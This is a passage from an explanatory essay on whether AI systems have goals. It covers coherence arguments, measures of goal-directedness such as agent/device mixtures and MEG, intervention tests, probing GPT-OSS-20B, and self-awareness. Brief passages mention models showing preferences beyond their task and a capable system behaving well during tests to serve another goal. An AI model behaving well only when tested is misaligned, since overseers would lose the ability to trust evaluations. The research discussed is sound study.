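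Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to the "health points" of video-game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but trying to maximize health points would not help a doctor build an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could be useful for that, but not for understanding how a liver works.

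Shah's disagreement with Grace turned out to be small. Grace distinguished "weakly" having goals (some drive towards something at least some of the time) from "strongly" having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that consistency arguments could help explain how a system goes from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, which mathematics alone can't establish.

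A chess engine is unlikely to reform itself. The values it assigns to a win, a draw and a loss are already consistent, and it has no way to examine or rewrite them. Its parts can still conflict, as when the Leela network picked one move although its own forecast favoured another. Because such conflicts lose games, developers have a reason to fix them, which improves the engine's play.

### Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

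In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines a related argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Its premises are that a system that violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss, as in the money pump, and that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.

Bales finds that the argument fails for the continuity axiom. The earlier robot, which refuses even a one-in-a-billion chance of a spill, might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and also a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk or a far smaller one. That may be a bad bargain, but the robot gets something it values each time, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

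Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every kind of exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce exploitable circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably keep voting this way because it rarely harms them much or because voting has other advantages.

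An inconsistency in preferences does harm only if somebody finds it and can exploit it, or if events happen to produce the same bad sequence of choices. Removing it takes effort that might do more good elsewhere. Fraudsters usually succeed by giving people false information, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Someone who wants to beat a chess engine would do better to look for positions it evaluates wrongly than for a cycle in its preferences.

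Making a system's preferences consistent can lead to choices that are worse by its original preferences. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must drop at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it might pay to swap C for A, even though the original system preferred C.

Bales thinks weaker versions of the argument may still hold. For example, AI might come close to maximising expected utility in the situations it encounters most often. But Bales concludes that it is sometimes more useful to ask which goals an AI will develop, if any, than to look for a formal model of how it makes decisions.

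### What training adds

In a recent comment on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, one reader argued that Shah's objection overlooks how training could give AI systems goals. If training scores a system on later results, it will penalize strategies that run in circles. A system could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but the commenter argued that training would remove that preference, just as evolution selects against animals that waste energy running in circles.

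The person replying thought this was a good argument, but said it supplies the premise that Shah said was missing. To predict that a capable AI will seek resources or resist interference, one must first show that it cares about outcomes. One reason to think it does is that developers increasingly train AI on results, but consistency alone gives no such reason. A system that wants to act at random, with no thought for the future, could do so perfectly without seeking anything. The person replying also expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default, but sees the lack of a proof as an important opening for alignment research.

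A third commenter thought the title of Shah's post was false and had misled many people, because Shah accepts that training a system to maximise reward can make it goal-directed. The dispute is mostly about what Shah's opponents had assumed, and the reply seems right about the logic.

The training argument holds only for detours that affect the grade, as chess shows. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, so a program that shuffled its rook back and forth in winning positions would throw away wins, and training would correct it. But if training grades only the final result, a program can shuffle once or twice and then win without any penalty.

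Training selects for behaviour, whether the system produces it by forecasting outcomes or by habit. There is a theorem that sufficiently general agents contain world models, but it doesn't establish which of these produces their behaviour, because an agent can contain a model without using it to choose.

Good results within a domain also don't show what a system would prefer outside it. *Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) points out that a chess program doesn't seek out more games to win more of them. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" if we consider only legal chess moves, but few of them would still look that way in the wider world. Training on chess doesn't favor those few, and any part of the program's network that modeled the wider world would be wasted.

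A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, not because they lack goals. The post's author answered that how narrowly a program is trained matters more than how many actions it can take. A language model trained to play chess could become very good at it without developing any desire to play.

The post is right that winning at chess is no evidence about preferences beyond the board, but its title overstates the case. A chess program's search still compares moves by their expected results after training, even if, as the post argues among other things, the program no longer gets a reward for winning.

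The same question applies to language models, which work in a much wider domain. One participant in another discussion observed that language models work hard on their current task but don't seek out more tasks, though they would if they liked completing tasks for its own sake. A researcher disagreed, citing experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that eliminated possible explanations one at a time. The researcher thought that neither confusion nor following instructions could fully explain the models' behavior, and that preferences extending beyond the current task had to be part of the explanation.

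## How can behaviour show whether a system prefers outcomes?

An observer who cannot look inside a system can describe its behaviour by listing how it responds to each input, or by naming an outcome and predicting that the system will do whatever brings it about. Both descriptions can fit everything the system has done so far, so researchers have looked for ways to measure which one fits better. Most of their methods build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

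### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical make-up. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online post about Dennett's idea, gives the example of predicting how a rock will slide down a slope. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing works as its designer intended, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do.

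People constantly take the intentional stance towards each other. If a woman has promised to meet a friend at noon, we can predict she will be there without knowing whether she will walk or take the bus. Someone who calculated the path of every atom would reach the same prediction with far more work, and might not notice that the walk and the bus ride both get her to the meeting.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus, with the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. He treats the intentional stance as an observer's choice, but thinks it picks out real patterns. He writes that these patterns "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor" (quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*).

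*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object, whether or not it really has beliefs, counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will act rationally. This standard is looser than Yudkowsky's definition of consequentialist cognition, because the system doesn't have to forecast anything.

### The thermostat

Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. We can describe it as a device that follows the rule "heat when it is cold", or as an agent with the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees". The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so neither has a clear advantage.

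In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) defended the second kind of description, writing that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

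McCarthy considered the hardest case for this view, a program whose complete code we have. We could predict everything it does by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs. But the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and we often can't observe the program's current state. Describing the program in terms of beliefs and goals may also let us state general facts about it that no finite number of simulations would establish. Such a description is probably closer to what the programmer had in mind, so it can help us find faults. Suppose a thermostat hangs next to a hot lamp and leaves the room cold. If we say it wrongly believes the room is warm, we know to check what the sensor is measuring before we take the switch apart.

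These reasons all concern limits on what people can know and calculate. McCarthy also noted that ascribing beliefs is easiest for machines we understand well, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines we don't understand well.

In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle recalls asking John McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is fine. Searle found this absurd, but McCarthy's claim was modest. Each belief corresponds to a state of the machine, so saying that the thermostat holds one of them tells us only which state it is in. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (gigasquid, 2012) adds that the thermostat has a single goal, that the room should be OK.

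The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reason to want more than this. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different sensations. A physiological account would probably not reveal anything common to these behaviours but absent from the rest of what the animal does. They belong together because they share the goal of getting food.

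An ordinary thermostat has only one way of warming a room, so its goal doesn't link different behaviours. Suppose we add a motor that closes the windows, another that opens the blinds when the sun is out, and a program that orders fuel when the tank is low. Each addition lengthens the list of rules needed to describe the system, but we can still predict most of what it does from the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees". Systems therefore differ in how much a goal simplifies the description of their behaviour. The ordinary thermostat is at the low end of this range, and we could in principle calculate where other systems fall.

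### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed such a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is a rule that gives an output for each input, possibly with some randomness. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the actions that best achieve it. An observer doesn't know in advance which device or which agent to consider, so each kind of description is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many candidates:

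M_d = Σ_d w_d P(actions | device d)

M_g = Σ_u w_u P(actions | agent with goal u)

The weights w_d and w_u say how plausible each candidate is before the observer has seen anything, and they add up to 1 within each mixture. If the observer starts by giving agents and devices equal chances, Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A mixture that allows many behaviours spreads its probability over all of them, which leaves less for the behaviour that occurs. A simple description that predicts the right actions therefore does better than a flexible one that could have fit any behaviour.

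Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move. Six kinds of square and four moves give 24 situations, and about 10^14 possible rules assign one move to each. Their agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. The agents know the layout of the grid but sometimes make mistakes, and the mixture averages over all possible rates of error.

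The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the triangle's path. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

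For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the two numbers differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so its path was e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the other. Because the two mixtures started with equal chances, the odds that the triangle is an agent are also about 940 to 1.

Running in circles is easy to describe as a set of reactions. If the circle is a small square, the triangle meets four situations about six times each and responds the same way every time. Under the device mixture, six identical responses to one situation have a probability of 6/(7 × 8 × 9), or 1 in 84. Four such situations come to about 17.7 on the table's scale, close to the actual score of 18.01 for 25 steps. Random guessing would score 34.7, which is better than the agent mixture's 37.48.

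The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The agent description still fit it better than the device description, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reactions was unlikely to get there. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed direction and went to a different one. Describing this path as the behaviour of an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower scores are better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description's score improved to 30.30.

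Bayes' rule only compares the descriptions included in the calculation, which is a weakness. In the last row of the table, the randomly moving triangle gets a 92% chance of being a device, although random guessing would score 138.6, better than both descriptions. The wall-following result has a similar limitation. The triangle's goal could also be to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were balloons.

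The same formula shows why the thermostat is a borderline case. If "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" give every observation the same probability, M_g and M_d change by the same factor, so further observation never changes the odds. The answer then depends only on the starting weights. Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for each description. A description ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

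This choice has its own drawback, because a program that contains a general planner and a goal is also a rule from inputs to outputs, and so counts as a device. The device description of any agent is therefore longer than its agent description by at most the length of the planner, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

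They think it can make sense to take the intentional stance towards a system, describing it as having goals, even if it only reacts. For example, AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without a tree search. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So a good score as an agent doesn't establish that a system forecasts outcomes, since a very effective set of reactions could get the same score.

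### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying a system as either an agent or a device. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), increases with how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

To calculate it, one needs to know what a system pursuing that function would do, including one that isn't very good at it. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that is possible. For each level they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

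π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the system observes, d is its action, and β measures how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. MEG is the predictive success of the best β, compared with guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, the formula adds up their contributions.

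Take a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policy that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires e^β to be four times e^(−β), so β = log 2. Its average log probability is

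0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing between two directions gives log(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese can be predicted perfectly, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that goes each way half the time scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse reaches or avoids the cheese by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

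Doubling all the utilities, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change MEG. It shouldn't, because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by choosing the best β for each utility function, and that β halves when the utilities double.

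MEG is also zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. If a system influences a distant outcome only through some intermediate states, it scores at least as high for those states as for the outcome. In the words of the paper, an agent that is goal-directed about next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". An observer could therefore find evidence of a long-term preference before the distant outcome occurs, but might mistake an intermediate state for the system's final goal.

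### Calculating it over many steps

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of an action depends on what comes later. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, using

Q_t(s, a) = E[U_t + (1/β) log Σ_a′ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, a′))]

An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action here. The logarithm replaces that with a softened maximum, which allows for the chance that the system will do something less than ideal. The algorithm then compares how much utility the real system gets with how much the predicted one gets, and adjusts β in proportion to the difference:

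β ← β + α (E_π[U] − E_πβ[U])

β starts at 0, where the predicted mouse gets 0 and the real mouse gets 0.6. β therefore rises to log 2, where the predicted mouse also gets 0.6. There is only one peak, so the procedure can't get stuck on a lower one.

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network together with β. This search may miss the best fit, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. Whether or not the utility function is known, the method requires running different policies in the system's environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough.

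MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, researchers made a good policy act at random on some steps. The score for the actual reward was 2.4 when 10% of steps were random, 0.20 at 50%, and close to zero from 60% on. The best utility function the network found scored higher, 26.1 at 10% and 2.9 at 50%, but its score also fell close to zero.

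In the other experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares, and measured an optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal's row and column | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gives a lower score, because more policies reach it and success is weaker evidence of trying. The small rise at the end is an exception. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does. The first row also shows that the search can miss the best utility function, since a network that could represent the actual reward should have scored at least 37.8.

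The optimal policy scores 37.8 for the original goal, but a policy that moves at random only 10% of the time scores 2.4. Much of this drop probably comes from the assumption behind MEG's predictions that a system makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Random moves break this assumption because they are as likely to take the system off the cliff as on a harmless detour.

### The choice of variables

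A system's MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Suppose a mouse turns left every time, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0 for preferences about the cheese, because no such preference predicts its movements better than guessing. It scores 0.69, the maximum, for preferences about its own movements, because a utility function that values turning left predicts them perfectly.

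The same is true of every deterministic policy if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, because an observer can then choose a function that rewards exactly what the system does, as Shah did with the twitching robot. The score is informative only if the utility function leaves out the actions and depends on something else, such as the states of the environment.

It is easy to test whether a chess program has preferences over outcomes, because its moves are distinct from the result of the game. This is harder for a language model that only produces text. MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its output, because the output consists of its actions. An observer would have to measure it with respect to something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or what a reader decides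 to do.

Recording too few variables causes the opposite error. A robot that fetches coffee or tea, whichever its user asks for, scores 0 if the observer records only which drink arrives, but scores the maximum if the observer also records the request. A low score may therefore mean only that the observer left out a relevant variable.

MEG also covers only the situations in which someone has measured the system. In CoinRun's original training levels, for example, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would have received the same score, so someone has to move the coin away from the end to tell them apart.

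### Changing how the world works

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

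0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. The mouse gets many trials to learn about the change. If it switches to choosing left in both cases, its choice depends on where the cheese is and on how its movements lead there. From a set of such experiments, an algorithm works out which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes they serve.

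Outcome devaluation experiments change how much a rat values an outcome, then check whether its behaviour changes too. An animal or machine in such a test needs trials in which it can learn about the change, because otherwise it can't respond to it, whatever it prefers.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test, as in Levine's air conditioner example. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy usually doesn't adapt after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world.

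On this view, a simple machine's preference lies partly in its designer or its training, much as pseudoconsequentialism traces a habit to its past results. But a network with fixed weights doesn't necessarily fail. The Sokoban network changed its plan when walls appeared because its input included them, and a language model can get information about a change from its prompt.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the test gives only a yes or a no. They also object that someone must label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events, and that the algorithm can find an agent under one labelling of a situation but not under another. They describe the algorithm as theoretical, whereas MEG is easy to program. But they accept that testing a system under changed conditions could separate its real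 goals from ones that merely fit its past behaviour, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

### Is there a difference to find?

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether behaviour can show that a system prefers outcomes. In the paper's setup, an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer may attribute to the system any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, as long as the system's behaviour gives it the best chance of achieving that goal if those beliefs are true.

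Every deterministic system provably has some combination of goal and beliefs for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, we can suppose that a triangle running in circles believes the slightest departure from its circle would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. Given that belief, running in circles is the only sensible choice.

This goes further than Shah's argument in one respect, because the goal can be as simple as making one event happen at least once. The peculiar beliefs do the rest. (A system that acts partly at random can be optimal too, but never uniquely so, since each of the behaviours it chooses between would do just as well.)

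McGregor and colleagues call their theorem, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and direct it at the approach of Orseau and colleagues. Every deterministic system is optimal for something, which undermines the expectation that agents behave in some distinctive way that a test could detect. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues write that their work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be distinguished in this way.

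The theorem rules out any test that checks only whether *some* goal and beliefs fit the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues instead test whether a short list of goals, with correct beliefs about the grid, predicts the path better than a set of reactions does. The circling triangle fails this test because fear of leaving the circle is not on the list. The theorem does show how much the result depends on the list and the weights, since an observer who gave enough weight to strange beliefs could classify any device as an agent.

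McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which attributions are better or more natural. They suspect it will rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. Dennett judged attributions by their usefulness to an observer, so the theorem doesn't refute his idea. But it does undermine the hope that behaviour alone could settle the question for every observer, whatever they assume.

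### Looking at behaviour and representations together

If a system's beliefs are unknown, researchers can look for them inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one step at a time. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

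The model usually acted as if it wanted to reach the goal. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring one direction.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key on it about two-thirds of the time.

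Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The association looks like a habit, although a weak preference for keys would produce the same moves. Researchers could test this by telling the model that picking up keys loses points and seeing whether it starts to avoid them.

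To find out what the model represented about the grid, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity from just before it began its written reasoning. The best probe identified the contents of up to 75.7% of squares, depending on the size of the grid. It captured the walls poorly but placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions.

A probe recovered the model's map of the grid, which made it possible to check whether the model's mistakes made sense on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. A system that prefers to reach the goal but is slightly wrong about where it is would make mistakes like these.

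That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in an open area two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look sensible. The recovered maps also explained the model's moves less well overall than the real grids did. On the recovered maps, 82.5% of moves were optimal, compared with about 87% on the real ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute this partly to their method, which picks a single square for the goal even when the probe's map spreads it over several.

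The researchers also used probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. The probes predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% by chance. For longer sequences, the activity before reasoning was more informative. Probes got the next five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The map also became harder to recover after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid to the next step.

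The study does not establish that the model uses these maps to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the goal or the model's position, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, adding a signal to a planned route reliably made the player take a different one.

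### Where the methods stand

There is still no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, as Arghal and colleagues wrote in 2026. The published tests are small. Orseau and colleagues used paths on a grid, MacDermott and colleagues ran CliffWorld on a laptop, and Arghal and colleagues studied one medium-sized language model in one kind of puzzle.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a measure designed to need less computation. It divides the probability that optimising a randomly chosen reward would produce a given policy by the probability that picking a policy at random would produce it. A classifier estimates this ratio. If it gives a policy a 90% probability of coming from reward optimisation, the policy scores 0.9/0.1 = 9.

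Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise from the internal activity of the language model LLaMA-2-7B whether the model had learned from feedback on a single word fragment per text or on all of them. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera assume that sparse feedback can stand in for a distant goal, but the classifier might be detecting some other trace of the training.

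All these measurements can confuse preference with ability, because a system that fails to reach an outcome may not prefer it or may be unable to reach it. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until GPT-OSS-20B came near them, the model retraced its steps needlessly and walked into known dead ends, so they dropped this version of the task. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring a model's goal-directedness relative to its abilities. They found that goal-directedness differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks.

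Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that there is a limit to what behaviour can reveal about an agent's goals when its world model differs from the real environment, or when conditions change. A capable system might also behave well during a test because that serves some other goal. An observer who sees only the test can't distinguish this from a real preference for behaving well.

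Narrow systems are easier to test. An experimenter can list the outcomes relevant to a chess program or a maze-solving network, easily change the board or the rules, and repeat the test thousands of times. If the program also has an explicit search, the experimenter can read in its code which results it ranks above others and check the behavioural score against that ranking.

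## Does acting on preferences require self-awareness?

A maze-solving network can pass a test of goal-directedness without showing signs that it represents itself. In people, preferences usually come with self-awareness. A woman who wants coffee typically knows that she wants it and that she is the one walking to the kitchen. Whether a machine with preferences needs similar knowledge depends on what "self-awareness" means, and people use the word for several different things.

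### What people call self-awareness

Some people use "self-awareness" to mean *consciousness*, and discussions of AI often conflate the two. If the coffee robot were conscious, bumping into a wall might feel like something to it, but it could have such experiences without ever thinking about itself.

Others use "self-awareness" to mean that a system has a *self-model*, a representation of itself as one thing in the world. The robot would have one if its map of the office included a machine with wheels, a battery and a route-planning program, and the robot used that entry as a description of itself.

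Self-awareness can also mean knowledge of one's own situation. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) distinguishes knowing a fact about oneself from knowing that the fact applies to oneself. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, before realising that he was that shopper. He already knew that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he realised it was his. In Ward's machine example, an AI system knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but it sends none because it does not know that it is one of those systems.

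Finally, people have attitudes towards their own desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Ward calls the broader ability *self-reflection*, and says it includes being able to change oneself as a result.

Awareness requires much less than self-awareness. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines it as the ability to take in information, keep it and use it to pursue a goal. This definition requires neither experience nor a unified subject, and the paper applies it to specialised machines such as swarms of firefighting drones. By this standard, any machine that acts on preferences is aware to some degree, since it has to use information about its surroundings. The coffee robot, for example, is aware of the cup but need not be aware of itself.

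### The argument from construction

The coffee robot can act on its preferences without representing itself as a chooser, because its designer can write its forecasts, utilities and selection rule without including any such representation.

To choose using the forecast P(s|a), the program needs only a list of outputs and a prediction for each. Although a is the robot's own action, the program doesn't need to represent who produces it. A chess engine searches the same way whether it is playing or analysing a game between two strangers.

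Perry raised a similar puzzle about people in 1986. When he reaches for a cup of coffee, he must know how far away it is from him, yet he is not in his own field of vision. His answer was that nothing in his thought has to stand for him. His vision always gives the cup's position relative to the body that is reaching, so the information can guide his arm without specifying whose arm it is. Similarly, a robot with a camera on its front can use what it sees to guide its movements without representing itself.

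The matter changes if the camera is on the ceiling. Suppose an office has two identical robots, each carrying coffee, and both receive the same overhead map. One robot on the map faces the desk, and the other faces a staircase. Driving forward delivers the coffee in one case (worth 1) and spills it in the other (worth −2). A robot that can't tell which of the two it is gets

EU(forward) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

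so it stays where it is, which is worth 0. If it first turns its wheels slightly, it can see which robot on the map moves. If that is the one facing the desk, driving forward is now worth 1.

This robot does need some knowledge of which shape on the map its commands will move, but that is just one more uncertain fact in its calculation. It doesn't have to represent that the shape contains a program or that the program has preferences.

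A machine needs to represent itself to have a preference about itself, just as it needs to represent coffee to have a preference for coffee. If two robots both prefer that someone delivers the coffee, either can leave the job to the other. But if each prefers to be the one that delivers it, each must be able to tell its own deliveries from the other's.

Philosophers of action now widely think that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Intentions might also seem to require a sense of self, because someone who intends to make coffee intends to be the one who makes it. But a machine can do much of what an intention does in planning without representing itself. It can store its chosen route as a list of turns and follow that route until something changes.

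The argument from construction therefore shows that acting on preferences requires neither a self-model nor attitudes towards one's own desires, and that it can require very little knowledge of one's situation. The argument is less conclusive about consciousness. Experience isn't part of the definition of forecasting, ranking and selecting, but it wouldn't appear in a complete wiring diagram of a human brain either. Someone who believes that a real preference must be capable of being felt will say that the coffee robot has only an imitation of one.

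### List and Pettit's robot

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit open their 2011 book *Group Agency* by describing a small robot on a table. It has wheels, a camera and levers, and when it finds a cylinder lying on its side, it moves over and sets the cylinder upright. They wanted an example of an agent simple enough to show what companies, courts and people have in common.

Pettit (2023) returns to the robot in *Five elements of group agency*, where the objects are glasses, cups and bottles. The robot counts as an agent because it pursues its goal flexibly, adjusting to each object's size, shape, distance and direction. A sunflower also moves reliably towards a result, but it adjusts only to the angle of the sun, and Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call the plant an agent. He treats it as a failure of belief if poor lighting misleads the robot about where a bottle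 is, and as a failure of action if the robot knocks a bottle at the edge of the table to the floor.

According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A robot that sets bottles upright has to represent that a bottle is on its side and be disposed to make it upright, but it doesn't have to represent that a robot is doing this.

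This robot might not meet Yudkowsky's stricter definition, because well-designed reactions could set bottles upright without a forecast. We can add a forecast to the robot. Suppose an upright bottle is worth 1, a bottle on its side 0 and a broken bottle −2. Lifting a bottle at the edge straight away succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise breaks it, so the expected value is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Dragging the bottle inwards first succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it on its side, so the expected value is 0.9.

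To predict these results, the robot's program needs the length of the levers and the force they exert. These are facts about the robot, but the program can store them as two numbers without linking them to a self, just as it can store the width of the table.

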